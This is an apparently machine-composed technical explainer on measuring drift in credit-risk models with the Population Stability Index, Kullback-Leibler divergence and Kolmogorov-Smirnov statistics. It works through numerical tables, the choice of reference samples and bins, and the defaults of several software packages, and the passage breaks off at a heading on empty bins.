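# Detecting drift in credit models with the Population Stability Index, Kullback-Leibler divergence and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests: thresholds and failure modes

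## What is compared when a credit model is checked for drift

A credit model estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Lenders build one from the records of past borrowers and then use it for years on new ones, who may gradually come to differ from the old. Such changes are called drift. To check for it, a lender measures how far the people it is scoring now differ from the people whose records were used to build the model. Banks mostly use the Population Stability Index (PSI), and two alternatives are Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. A lender can calculate all three on the day the applications arrive, long before anyone knows who will repay, but none of them uses any information about defaults.

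### From characteristics to a probability of default

Most writing on these checks is about scorecards. A scorecard is a table that assigns points to facts about the applicant, called characteristics, such as income, time with the current employer or number of recent credit enquiries. Each characteristic has bins, which are ranges (income below $30,000) or categories (renter, home owner). Each bin is worth a number of points, and the applicant's points add up to a credit score.

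The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a March 2007 chapter of the US deposit insurer's examination manual, puts the usual minimum for building a scorecard at 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad accounts and about 750 rejected applicants. The lender has to guess how the rejected applicants would have performed. The definition of "bad" varies by lender, but for borrowers with sound credit it normally includes anyone 90 days or more behind on payments.

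The points come from default rates. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. As an invented example, suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 defaulted, and that the lowest income bin contains 2,000 of these borrowers, of whom 200 defaulted. That bin then holds 40% of all the defaulters but only about 19% of the people who repaid (1,800 of 9,500). The bin's "weight of evidence" is the natural logarithm of the second share divided by the first, or about −0.75. A negative value means the bin has more than its share of defaulters. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, then sets a multiplier for each characteristic, so that overlapping characteristics, such as income and occupation, do not count the same risk twice.

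The last step is to change the scale. On one scale that the FDIC chapter mentions, the odds double every 20 points. If 600 points represents odds of 19 good borrowers to one bad, the probability of default (PD) at that score is 5%. If the regression leaves income at full weight, an applicant in the lowest income bin loses about 22 points. That leaves 578 points, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 and a PD of 10%, the same as that bin's default rate in the lender's records. An applicant who also gains 30 points for having few recent credit enquiries ends with 608 points and a PD of just under 4%.

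On its own, a score only ranks people. The lender turns it into a probability of default (PD) by matching scores to default rates, and that match can become outdated. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart implies that one in 20 people with a given score will go bad, while the bank finds that five in 20 do. The ranking may still be good, but the PDs are far too low.

### Why the answer comes late

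Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simple test of a scorecard. A lender takes on 100 customers with an average PD of 5% over the next 12 months. If the scorecard is accurate, about five of them will default, and the lender can check this at the end of the period. A group this small gives only weak evidence, because if the true rate is 5% and defaults are independent of each other, the number of defaults will still fall anywhere from one to nine about 97% of the time. A larger group gives stronger evidence, but the lender still has to wait 12 months for the full count.

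A lender can test a 12-month PD only on borrowers it accepted at least a year ago, and it may have changed its advertising, products or approval rules since. The model is based on even older loans, because their outcomes had to be known before the lender could build it. The FDIC chapter acknowledges that scorecards might be considered antiquated on the day they go into service.

A lender can check a credit model for drift without knowing loan outcomes by comparing two samples. The reference sample consists of the borrowers or applicants used to build the model, or another fixed group chosen as a baseline. The current sample consists of recent borrowers or applicants. The lender sorts both into the same bins, works out what share of each sample falls in each bin, and compares the two sets of shares. In *The Applied Use of Population Stability Index (PSI) in SAS® Enterprise Miner™*, Pruitt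 (2010), of the card lender PREMIER Bankcard, gives the example of comparing customer records from January with a matching sample from August.

The three statistics are different ways of reducing those two sets of shares to one number:

- The PSI adds up the changes in every bin's share, giving extra weight to changes that are large in proportion to the bin.
- KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and its value depends on which of the two comes first.
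- The KS statistic is the largest gap between two running totals, the share of the reference sample at or below a given value and the share of the current sample at or below it.

### Population shift and risk shift

If the 100 customers produce 12 defaults, du Pisanie and colleagues see two possible explanations. The mix of customers may have changed so much that the model no longer represents them (a population shift), or customers with the same characteristics may have become riskier (a risk shift). Machine-learning papers call the first covariate shift and the second concept drift or concept shift. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) traces these terms to general work on "dataset shift" from 2009 onwards, including a 2012 taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues.

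The difference strongly affects what the PSI can detect. Suppose a lender's reference sample is split evenly between group A, where 2% of borrowers default within the year, and group B, where 8% do, and the model predicts both rates correctly.

| | Reference sample | After a population shift | After a risk shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of borrowers in A and B | 50% and 50% | 30% and 70% | 50% and 50% |
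| Default rate in A and B | 2% and 8% | 2% and 8% | 2% and 10.4% |
| Average PD from the model | 5% | 6.2% | 5% |
| Defaults that actually follow | 5% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| PSI against the reference sample | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

After either change, 62 borrowers in every 1,000 default, up from 50. The population shift raises the PSI to 0.17, but the model still predicts the extra defaults correctly because it already assigns group B a higher risk and group B's share has grown. The risk shift leaves the PSI, KL divergence and the KS statistic at zero, because all three depend only on the shares in the first row, but the model underpredicts defaults by 12 per 1,000. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same problem in fraud detection, where attackers can craft transactions that get legitimate-looking scores even though the real boundary between fraudulent and legitimate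 transactions has moved.

Real population shifts are rarely as harmless as the one in the table, where the model is exactly right about both groups. A real model is an approximation, and it is least accurate for the kinds of borrowers that were rare in its training data. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, gives this as the main reason for concern about covariate shift: the relationship between characteristics and default may be unchanged, but the new borrowers have characteristics that the old data barely covered. A population shift is therefore a reason to doubt the model's PDs, but it does not show that they are wrong.

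A third kind of change fits neither description neatly. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in the last two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and, for marketing purposes, runs a check on everybody. Every potential customer now has one more enquiry on file, but none of them has become riskier. They class this as unstable measurement rather than a real change in the population, and say that it has no true effect on the model's accuracy. That last claim is hard to accept, because the scorecard would still deduct points for the extra enquiry and the affected applicants would receive PDs that are too high. They are surely right, though, that no stability statistic can tell this case from a real change in the applicants, since the distribution across bins changes in both.

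### Checking the score and checking each characteristic

A lender can check for drift in the final score or in any single characteristic. *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes a separate report for each. The population stability report applies the PSI to applicants' scores, divided into bands. The characteristic analysis report covers individual characteristics, and the handbook suggests using it to find out why the score has shifted. Pruitt also checks the score first and then each variable behind it, and notes that a single variable may be the whole cause. Lenders often call the PSI of a single characteristic the characteristic stability index, a name that Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, take from Siddiqi's standard textbook on scorecards.

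Checking the score first saves work, but it can miss changes in characteristics that offset each other. Suppose a tenth of applicants fall into a lower income bin and lose 20 points, but the same people gain 20 points because they have been longer in their jobs. Their scores stay the same, so a check on the score shows no drift, although a tenth of the population has changed bins on two characteristics. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that the average PD can likewise hold steady while two characteristics move in opposite directions. The PDs may still be correct, but the lender would want to know about these shifts because the next change may not cancel out. A lender that opens the characteristic report only after the score has moved will miss them.

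The characteristics also restrict the choice of statistic. The KS statistic compares running totals, which require ordered bins, and a characteristic such as application channel (branch, online, phone, marketing call) has no order. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the PSI works for such characteristics, unlike the KS statistic, because it needs only the share in each category.

### Two quantities called KS

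In a typical validation report, the KS statistic measures how well the score separates borrowers who defaulted from those who did not. Credit scorers use "KS" in this sense much more often than for drift over time. The OCC's handbook lists the KS measure as the test of discriminatory power and the PSI as the test of stability.

Both cases use the same arithmetic, the largest gap between two running totals, but they compare different groups. Slides from an OCC workshop (2006) give a validation example with about 24,000 defaulted accounts and a million others, sorted from the riskiest score upwards. Counting up to a score of 40 covers 56.82% of the defaulters but only 30.36% of the non-defaulters. This gap of 26.46 points is the widest at any score, so the KS is about 26.5 on a scale from 0 for a useless score to 100 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

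The drift version of KS compares the scores of the same accounts, defaulters and non-defaulters together, with the scores of next year's accounts. Of the current accounts, 31% score 40 or less. If 36% of next year's accounts do, and the gap is no wider at any other score, the drift KS is 5 percentage points. This calculation doesn't require knowing which accounts defaulted.

A lender also wants the separation KS to be high and the drift KS to be low. Suppose next year's accounts fill the score ranges in exactly the same proportions as before, but the default rate is now the same at every score. The drift KS is then 0, the best possible result, and the separation KS is also 0, the worst possible. Wang uses "KS deterioration" to mean a fall in separation. The phrase "KS fell" alone could mean good news or bad. From here on, "KS statistic" means the drift version unless the text refers to separation.

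The separation KS uses outcomes but does not check the accuracy of the PDs because, as the OCC stresses in its slides, it does not compare actual with predicted defaults. If every borrower's risk doubled, defaulters would still cluster at the low scores much as before, so the separation KS would hardly change.

### Where the statistics come from

None of the three methods began in banking. The KS test comes from work by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov in the 1930s. KL divergence is named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who wrote a 1951 paper on measuring how well data can discriminate between two statistical populations. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* lists "directed divergence" as another name for it, which fits because the value can change when the two distributions are swapped.

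The version that adds the results from both directions is older than the one-way version. Potgieter and colleagues credit it to a 1948 work by the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys. The earliest source they know of for the name "Population Stability Index" is a 1994 book by Edward Lewis, which also popularised the cut-off values that many lenders still use. A housing-finance library lists *An Introduction to Credit Scoring* by Lewis (1992), apparently an earlier edition, so the name may be slightly older. According to Potgieter and colleagues, Lewis did not state a statistical hypothesis for the index to test, and advised only that users can trust that the population has not changed if the two sets of scores are close.

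The PSI seems to have spread among lenders as working code, with little theory attached. Pruitt recalls that in 2009 Federal Reserve auditors asked PREMIER Bankcard how it checked that the components of its models were stable. A colleague asked an instructor at the software company SAS for help and received a sample program. Its author wrote in the comments that the program used ten bins because of a liking for the word "decile", and that the PSI is "basically (I think) a divergence type statistic". *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) shows algebraically that this guess was correct. The PSI is exactly Jeffreys's measure, the sum of the KL divergences between the two distributions in each direction.

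## Calculating the three statistics on one score table

Potgieter and colleagues publish bin counts for several anonymised portfolios at a large South African financial services company. One of them, with 2,000 borrowers in ten bins, can illustrate all three statistics. If this portfolio still matched the reference sample, each bin would hold 200 borrowers. The actual counts, from first bin to last, are 160, 170, 170, 178, 180, 210, 210, 220, 242 and 260.

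The table below adds a fictional PD for each bin, only to show what a shift does to expected defaults. The example also assumes that the bins are score bands running from the lowest scores to the highest. Potgieter and colleagues list every portfolio's counts from smallest to largest, probably because they sorted them, so we can't tell from the data which bin held the riskiest borrowers.

| Bin | Fictional PD | Reference share | Current share | Change in share | ln(current ÷ reference) | PSI term |
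|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.100 | 0.080 | −0.020 | −0.223 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.100 | 0.085 | −0.015 | −0.163 | 0.0024 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.100 | 0.085 | −0.015 | −0.163 | 0.0024 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.100 | 0.089 | −0.011 | −0.117 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.100 | 0.090 | −0.010 | −0.105 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 3% | 0.100 | 0.105 | +0.005 | +0.049 | 0.0002 |
| 7 | 2% | 0.100 | 0.105 | +0.005 | +0.049 | 0.0002 |
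| 8 | 1.5% | 0.100 | 0.110 | +0.010 | +0.095 | 0.0010 |
| 9 | 1% | 0.100 | 0.121 | +0.021 | +0.191 | 0.0040 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.100 | 0.130 | +0.030 | +0.262 | 0.0079 |
| Total | | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | | 0.0250 |

The average PD is 5.75% with the reference shares and 5.03% with the current ones. Borrowers have moved towards the safer bins, and the model now predicts about 101 defaults among the 2,000 instead of 115.

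### The PSI

Write r for a bin's share of the reference sample and c for its share of the current sample. The formula is

PSI = Σ (c − r) × ln(c ÷ r)

where Σ means "add up over all the bins" and ln is the natural logarithm. Bin 1 shrank from 0.10 to 0.08, a change of −0.02. The logarithm of 0.08 ÷ 0.10 is −0.223, and the product of the two is 0.0045. The ten products add up to 0.0250, the value that Potgieter and colleagues report.

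No bin can add a negative amount to the PSI. If a bin's share rises, the change and the logarithm are both positive, and if it falls, both are negative, so their product is positive either way. The terms therefore never cancel, and a lender can read each one as that bin's part of the total. Here bins 1, 9 and 10 account for nearly two thirds of the PSI.

The PSI's usual cut-offs assume natural logarithms, but a spreadsheet's LOG function normally uses base 10. With base 10, this table gives a PSI of 0.0109, less than half the correct value, and nothing in the output would look wrong.

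When the changes are small, the PSI is close to the chi-square divergence, Σ (c − r)² ÷ r, which is 0.0256 for this table. The PSI is easy to misread because it grows roughly with the square of the changes. Doubling every change in the table multiplies it by about four, from 0.025 to 0.100. A PSI of 0.10 therefore reflects changes only about 1.4 times as large as a PSI of 0.05 does, if the pattern across bins is the same. Whether either value calls for action depends on the lender's cut-off.

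### KL divergence in each direction

KL divergence uses the same logarithm but multiplies it by one of the two shares, where the PSI uses the difference between them. That makes two versions:

KL, current first = Σ c × ln(c ÷ r)

KL, reference first = Σ r × ln(r ÷ c)

The next table shows the calculations for both, along with the running totals for the KS statistic. The totals in the bottom row come from unrounded figures.

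| Bin | KL term, current first | KL term, reference first | Running total, reference | Running total, current | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0179 | +0.0223 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 2 | −0.0138 | +0.0163 | 0.200 | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| 3 | −0.0138 | +0.0163 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 4 | −0.0104 | +0.0117 | 0.400 | 0.339 | 0.061 |
| 5 | −0.0095 | +0.0105 | 0.500 | 0.429 | **0.071** |
| 6 | +0.0051 | −0.0049 | 0.600 | 0.534 | 0.066 |
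| 7 | +0.0051 | −0.0049 | 0.700 | 0.639 | 0.061 |
| 8 | +0.0105 | −0.0095 | 0.800 | 0.749 | 0.051 |
| 9 | +0.0231 | −0.0191 | 0.900 | 0.870 | 0.030 |
| 10 | +0.0341 | −0.0262 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Total | 0.0126 | 0.0124 | | | |

Adding the two KL terms for any bin gives its PSI term. For bin 10, 0.0341 − 0.0262 = 0.0079. This works because ln(r ÷ c) is ln(c ÷ r) with the sign reversed, so the sum of the two terms is c × ln(c ÷ r) − r × ln(c ÷ r), which is (c − r) × ln(c ÷ r). The two KL totals, 0.0126 and 0.0124, add up to the PSI of 0.0250.

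Unlike PSI terms, individual KL terms can be negative, so they are a poor guide to where a shift happened. For example, bin 10's current-first term is 2.7 times the total. The total can never be negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x. Substituting x = r ÷ c, multiplying by c and adding up over the bins shows that the sum of c × ln(r ÷ c) is at most the sum of r − c, which is zero because both sets of shares add up to 1. KL divergence is the first sum with its sign reversed, so it is at least zero.

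The two KL directions nearly agree here because the shift is small. They differ more when a bin almost empties or a new one appears. Suppose a group of borrowers falls from 10% of the reference sample to 1% of the current one, and all other borrowers are in a single second bin. The reference-first KL is 0.144 and the current-first KL is 0.071. If the group instead grows from 1% to 10%, the two values swap. The PSI is 0.216 in both cases.

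Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, says that reference-first KL divergence is sensitive to disappearing groups and current-first to new groups, and recommends current first as the default for monitoring. That makes sense for lending, because a model's PDs are least reliable for borrowers who were rare in its training data, while a group that has stopped applying does little harm to the predictions for everyone else. The PSI gives the two changes equal weight.

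Anyone who switches between the statistics also has to change the cut-off. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) shows that when two samples come from the same distribution, KL divergence is about half the PSI. Across 10,000 simulated pairs of samples, each with 500 observations in ten bins, the PSI averaged 0.0183 and KL divergence 0.0091. Both were above zero only because the samples differed by chance. The same ratio holds for small real shifts, as the table shows. If a lender switched from the PSI to KL divergence but kept its cut-off, a shift would have to be about 40% larger to set off an alert.

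### The KS statistic

The formula for the largest gap between the running totals is

KS = the largest value of |C − R| over all the bins

where C and R are the running totals of c and r. The gap widens as far as bin 5, where the running totals are 0.500 and 0.429, and then narrows. So the KS statistic is 0.071.

The KS statistic is easier to interpret than the other two. The lower half of the score range should hold 1,000 of the 2,000 borrowers but holds only 858, a shortfall of 142, or 7.1% of all borrowers. Doubling every change in the table would double the KS statistic to 0.142 but roughly quadruple the PSI.

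A lender can also calculate the KS statistic on the raw scores, without bins. The result will be the same or larger, because the widest gap between the two cumulative distributions may fall inside a bin.

### Why the PSI has no upper limit

The logarithm of a ratio grows without end as one of the shares approaches zero. Crooks (2008), in *Inequalities between the Jenson-Shannon and Jeffreys divergences*, shows the effect with two bins, fixing the shares in one distribution and letting one bin of the other shrink towards nothing. The PSI then rises to infinity. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, a relative of KL divergence, levels off instead. It compares each sample with the average of the two:

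JS = ½ Σ c × ln(c ÷ m) + ½ Σ r × ln(r ÷ m), where m = (c + r) ÷ 2

In the example below, one bin holds 10% of the reference sample and a shrinking share of the current sample, and a second bin holds everyone else.

| Current share of the bin | PSI | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.216 | 0.022 |
| 0.1% | 0.466 | 0.033 |
| 0.01% | 0.701 | 0.036 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.036 |

When the bin's share falls from 1% to 0.01% of borrowers, less than a hundredth of the population moves, yet the PSI more than triples. The JS divergence rises by only about 60%, and it is still defined when the bin is empty, because the average m is above zero as long as either sample has someone in the bin. A lender has to deal with empty bins before calculating the PSI.

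The JS divergence has a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.693, which it reaches when the two samples share no bins. Tom (2022), in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*, divides it by ln 2 so that it runs from 0 to 100%. If each sample is spread evenly over eight categories and six of these are common to both, the result is 25%, the share of each sample with no counterpart in the other. The PSI for the same samples would be infinite, so the lender could not use it to measure how much they differ.

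For the ten-bin table, the JS divergence is 0.0031, one eighth of the PSI. That ratio holds for any small shift, and Crooks's inequality implies that the JS divergence is never more than an eighth of the PSI. No multiple of the JS divergence limits the PSI in the same way, so the PSI can be very large even when the JS divergence is modest.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* still recommends the PSI for monitoring, on the grounds that it is more sensitive than the JS divergence and that missing real drift is worse than a false alarm. But for small shifts the two measures are almost proportional, so a lender that divides its PSI cut-off by eight will get nearly the same alerts from the JS divergence. The extra sensitivity appears mainly when a bin is close to empty in one sample, where a handful of borrowers can decide the result. A better reason to stay with the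 PSI is that lenders have decades of experience with its values.

### The same formula as the Information Value

When lenders choose characteristics for a scorecard, they often rank them by Information Value. Let g be a bin's share of the borrowers who repaid and b its share of those who defaulted. Then

Information Value = Σ (g − b) × ln(g ÷ b)

The Information Value uses the same formula as the PSI, but it compares good borrowers with bad ones instead of earlier borrowers with later ones. Its logarithm is the weight of evidence, from which the scorecard's points come.

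The fictional PDs are enough to calculate the Information Value of the reference sample. Bin 1 holds 34.8% of the expected defaulters but only 8.5% of the expected repayers, so it contributes 0.371. The ten bins sum to an Information Value of 1.11, more than 40 times the PSI of the same table. A high Information Value is desirable because it means that the score separates the two groups well. Du Pisanie and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from Siddiqi's textbook that counts 0.3 or more as strong predictive ability, whereas *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* uses "strong" from 0.10. Neither scale can be used to decide how large a PSI should worry a lender.

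### What happens when the bins change places

The PSI, KL divergence and JS divergence do not depend on the order of the bins. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* adds that the PSI ignores the distances between bins. The KS statistic does depend on the order. Rearranging the ten current shares from the table, while keeping the reference shares at 10% and the PDs with their bins, shows this difference.

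| Arrangement of the ten current shares | PSI | KS | Average PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the riskiest bin, largest in the safest (as in the table) | 0.025 | 0.071 | 5.03% |
| Largest in the riskiest bin, smallest in the safest | 0.025 | 0.071 | 6.63% |
| Mixed: 170, 260, 170, 220, 160, 242, 178, 210, 180, 210 borrowers | 0.025 | 0.015 | 5.71% |

Expected defaults rise by 18 from the original 115 under the reversed arrangement and fall by 14 under the original arrangement, but the PSI is the same for both. Folpmers (2021) describes this as a flaw of the index, which doesn't account for how risky each PD group is. The KS statistic is also the same for both, but only because the formula drops the sign of the gap. A lender that keeps the sign will see whether borrowers have moved up or down the score range.

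In the mixed arrangement, gains and losses alternate, so the running totals stay close together. The KS statistic falls to 0.015, and the average PD is almost back at 5.75%. For these counts, 0.015 and 0.071 are the lowest and highest KS values that any order can produce. If Potgieter and colleagues did sort the counts, the KS statistic for the bank's own order could lie anywhere in that range.

Reordering the rows does not always change KS, though. Tom rearranges a ten-row table of two classes, using KS to measure the separation between them. One new order lowers KS from 0.399 to 0.236, while the Information Value stays at 0.860. Another order leaves KS unchanged too, because it only moves rows within each side of the widest gap between the classes' cumulative distributions.

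The KS statistic also doesn't reflect how far borrowers move between bins. Suppose 5% of all borrowers move out of bin 1. If they move to bin 2, the average PD falls from 5.75% to 5.35%, and if they move to bin 10, it falls to 4.78%. Either way, the PSI is 0.055 and the KS statistic is 0.05. Tom's alternative for numeric characteristics adds up the gaps between the running totals over the whole range, adjusted for the size of each bin, so it reflects how far borrowers have moved. It gives 1% for the move to bin 2 and 9% for the move to bin 10.

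For ordered data, then, the PSI discards useful information. *Goodness-of-fit tests for discrete data* (1977), a review in the journal *Biometrics*, recommends the KS test for ordered categories because it uses the ordering. For unordered ones, the advantage becomes a defect. Suppose the shares of applications by channel change as follows:

| Channel | Reference share | Current share |
|---|---|---|
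| Branch | 40% | 30% |
| Online | 30% | 40% |
| Phone | 20% | 10% |
| Marketing call | 10% | 20% |

The KS statistic is 0.10 with the channels in this order and 0.20 if the lender lists phone before online, although the applicants are the same. The PSI is 0.196 in both cases. Category order has no effect on the KS statistic only when a characteristic has two categories, because reversing them leaves the gap unchanged.

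## Choosing the reference sample and the bins

To calculate a PSI, a monitoring team has to choose a reference period, whose records to include, and where to cut the bins. Each choice can change the result by more than most real shifts do. Monitoring software sets some of these by default, and the defaults differ between packages.

### Which period to compare with

According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), the usual reference is the development sample, the data used to build the model. A lender could also compare each month with the previous month or with the same month a year earlier.

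Two invented cases show how much the choice of reference sample matters. In the first, the share of applications made online starts at 30% and rises by one percentage point every month. In the second, farmers make up 10% of applicants in ordinary months and 25% every March, and the development sample comes from ordinary months. Each check uses two bins, online or not in the first case and farmer or not in the second.

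| PSI against: | Development sample | Previous month | Same month last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online share after 12 months (42%) | 0.063 | 0.0004 | 0.063 |
| Online share after 24 months (54%) | 0.242 | 0.0004 | 0.058 |
| Online share after 36 months (66%) | 0.544 | 0.0004 | 0.060 |
| Farmers in March | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0 |
| Farmers in April | 0 | 0.165 | 0 |

After three years the online share has more than doubled, but the comparison with the previous month never rises above 0.0005. The comparison with last year measures only twelve months of drift at a time, not the total. A lender that moves its reference forward every year to the latest "stable" period has the same problem, because each year's drift becomes part of the next year's baseline.

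Using the development sample as the reference catches the slow drift but produces a high PSI every March. Using the previous month is worse because it produces two high values, one when the farmers arrive and another when they leave. A development sample that covers a full year, with equal numbers from each month, lowers the March PSI only to 0.13.

It is probably best to keep the development sample as the main reference and use the same month last year to interpret the result. A high value against the development sample and a low one against last year's suggests a seasonal pattern or an old shift. A seasonal alert still reflects a real difference between the March applicants and the people the model was built on. If farmers were rare in the development data, their PDs may be poor every March.

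*Ongoing Monitoring*, Ketchbrook Analytics' guide to an R package for scorecards, suggests checking several recent periods against the development sample. In its example, 26.5% of last month's 200 loans fall in the top score band, up from 15.3% in development, and the PSI is 0.096. A simulated sample from three months earlier looks much more like the development data, so the guide suggests that last month's difference may be random noise. That is doubtful, because the guide's own chi-squared test gives a 0.4% probability of so large a difference arising by chance, and poultry farms have gone from 10.3% of loans to 22.5%. A real shift that began last month would look the same, so the earlier periods can help date a change but can't show that it is noise.

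### Whose records to compare

A lender can check for drift among all applicants, approved applicants, or existing accounts. These groups differ greatly in size. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, a typical South African bank can easily score more than 10,000 customers a month for a new product, while the department that sets aside money for loan losses may re-score millions of existing customers each month.

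A sample of all existing accounts is slow to show changes in new lending. Suppose a group's share of new accounts rises from 10% to 25% and stays there. If accounts opened since the change make up a fifth of the book after a year, the group's share of the whole book is only 13%. The PSI is 0.165 for new accounts and 0.009 for the book. Both values are correct, but the one for new accounts is relevant to current lending decisions. Some people may also appear in both samples. Potgieter and colleagues mention this overlap as one reason for treating the reference shares as fixed, since standard two-sample tests assume independent samples.

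Checking only approved applicants hides changes among the people the lender turns down. Suppose each of ten score bands holds 10% of the reference applicants, and the lender rejects the lowest two. If those two bands each grow to 15% of applicants and the others shrink in proportion, the PSI is 0.054 for all applicants but zero for approved ones. This check can also signal drift when the applicant population hasn't changed. If the lender starts rejecting the third band too, that band empties among approved borrowers, and the policy change alone makes the PSI infinite.

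Du Pisanie and colleagues report an argument for leaving out any level of a characteristic whose applicants never get credit, because the accuracy of their PDs doesn't affect the bank's profits. Leaving these levels out is reasonable when checking the model, but the lender has to rescale the remaining shares to add up to 100%. Otherwise, in the example above, the eight remaining bands would show a PSI of 0.013 only because the rejected bands had grown.

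### Where the bins come from

For a score, Ketchbrook Analytics lists three options: bins with equal numbers of development cases, bins of equal width such as 20 points, or a hybrid that moves the equal-count boundaries to rounder numbers. Equal-width bins are easier to read, but some may hold very few cases. Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise against them for PDs, which are usually bunched near zero. In the ten-bin portfolio from the previous section, PD bins five percentage points wide would put 60% of the reference borrowers in the safest bin, and the PSI would fall from 0.025 to 0.016.

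Many lenders cannot choose their bins freely. Potgieter and colleagues note that product lines, business units or rating grades that comply with the Basel banking rules often fix the bins in advance. A move between rating grades is meaningful to the lender, but some grades may be nearly empty.

For a single characteristic, the obvious bins are the ones the model already uses. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend testing these as the main indicator, because movement between them changes applicants' points, and testing the ungrouped values as an early warning. In the scorecard they simulate, one income bin runs from 30,000 to 70,000. An applicant whose income falls from 69,000 to 31,000 stays in that bin, so neither the PSI nor the applicant's points change. Movement inside a bin therefore has no immediate effect on a scorecard's PD, but it may be the start of a move into the next bin. If a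 machine-learning model takes income as a raw number, however, its PD can change while the PSI stays at zero.

Tied values limit how evenly a lender can cut the bins. Half the customers in the same simulated scorecard have no credit card with another provider, so a single value fills five deciles. According to *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, the statistics package Minitab targets about 10% of the baseline data in each bin, keeps equal values together, and merges the last bin into its neighbour if it has less than half the intended size. Ketchbrook Analytics aimed for six bins of 16.7% each but got bins from 14.2% to 19.4%, because a scorecard with three characteristics allows few different totals. Unequal bins are fine as long as both samples use the same ones.

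Missing values need their own bin. Suppose 2% of reference applicants have no recorded income and a change to the application form raises this to 12%, with the remaining incomes distributed as before. The PSI is 0.19 with a bin for missing values, but zero if the lender drops the incomplete records.

### The same shift through different bins

The table shows how much the number of bins matters when reference scores are normally distributed with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 60, and every score then drops by 20 points. On the scale from the first section, that drop halves everyone's odds of repaying. The table uses the exact share of scores in each bin, so it has no sampling noise.

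| Bins | PSI | KS statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Two, split at 660 | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| Two, split at 600 | 0.070 | 0.131 |
| Five with equal reference shares | 0.099 | 0.132 |
| Ten with equal reference shares | 0.106 | 0.132 |
| Twenty with equal reference shares | 0.109 | 0.132 |
| No bins | 0.111 | 0.132 |

Merging bins never raises the PSI and can lower it. Going from ten bins to twenty adds little to the PSI here, but using only two misses a large part of the shift, and misses more when the split is far from the middle. The KS statistic hardly changes as long as a bin boundary lies near the widest gap between the cumulative distributions. Because the PSI depends on the bins, a lender that reports it without them leaves out part of the result. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend reporting it for several numbers of bins.

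With real samples, extra bins also add chance differences, so any statistical threshold has to rise with the number of bins. Karasan and Hekimoğlu say 10 to 20 bins are typical in credit risk. Domino Data Lab's *Supported binning methods* warns that more than 20 can cause false alarms in its monitoring product.

### Why swapping the samples can change the PSI

The PSI formula gives the same result whichever sample comes first, but only if the bins stay fixed. Most software sets the bins from the reference sample, so swapping the samples moves the boundaries. Ba credits Yurdakul and Naranjo, who worked out the index's statistical properties, with the point that the PSI is therefore only formally symmetric for continuous data. The documentation for *DropHighPSIFeatures*, in the Python package Feature-engine, simply calls the PSI "not symmetric".

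The PSI can change substantially depending on which sample sets the bin boundaries. Suppose reference incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100,000, while 70% of current incomes are spread evenly below 50,000 and 30% evenly between 50,000 and 100,000. Two bins split at the reference median of 50,000 give a PSI of 0.169. If the lender swaps the samples and splits at the current median, about 35,700, the PSI is 0.084. Anyone who recalculates an old PSI or compares two lenders' figures needs to know which sample set the boundaries.

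Cutting bins on both samples combined causes a different problem, because the boundaries move every month. jbbqqf (2026), in *fix(stattests): honor n_bins in get_binned_data for numeric features*, a proposed correction to the open-source monitoring library Evidently, found that the library did this for numeric data and ignored the number of bins the user requested, returning eleven when asked for five. It used Sturges' rule, which sets the number of bins from the logarithm of the sample size and makes them equally wide. With 20,000 combined records, the rule gives 16 bins. If one applicant enters an income of 10 million by mistake, each bin is 625,000 wide, nearly everyone falls into the first bin, and the PSI is close to zero even if ordinary incomes have shifted.

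Other packages differ in less dramatic ways:

| Software | Default treatment of numeric data |
|---|---|
| Minitab | About ten bins of equal count, cut on the reference |
| Feature-engine | Ten bins of equal count, cut on the reference; a floor of 0.0001 for empty bins; an error if values are missing |
| rapidstats' *Drift* | Freedman-Diaconis rule, applied to the reference; a floor of 0.0001 for empty bins; a separate bin for missing values |
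| Domino Data Lab | Freedman-Diaconis rule, with at most 20 bins; an extra bin for values outside the range of the training data |
| Evidently, before the proposed correction | Sturges' rule, applied to both samples combined |

The Freedman-Diaconis rule sets the bin width at twice the interquartile range divided by the cube root of the sample size, which gives about 150 bins for 100,000 normally distributed scores. Domino caps the number of bins at 20, but the default in rapidstats, a Python package, would use all 150.

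### Empty bins

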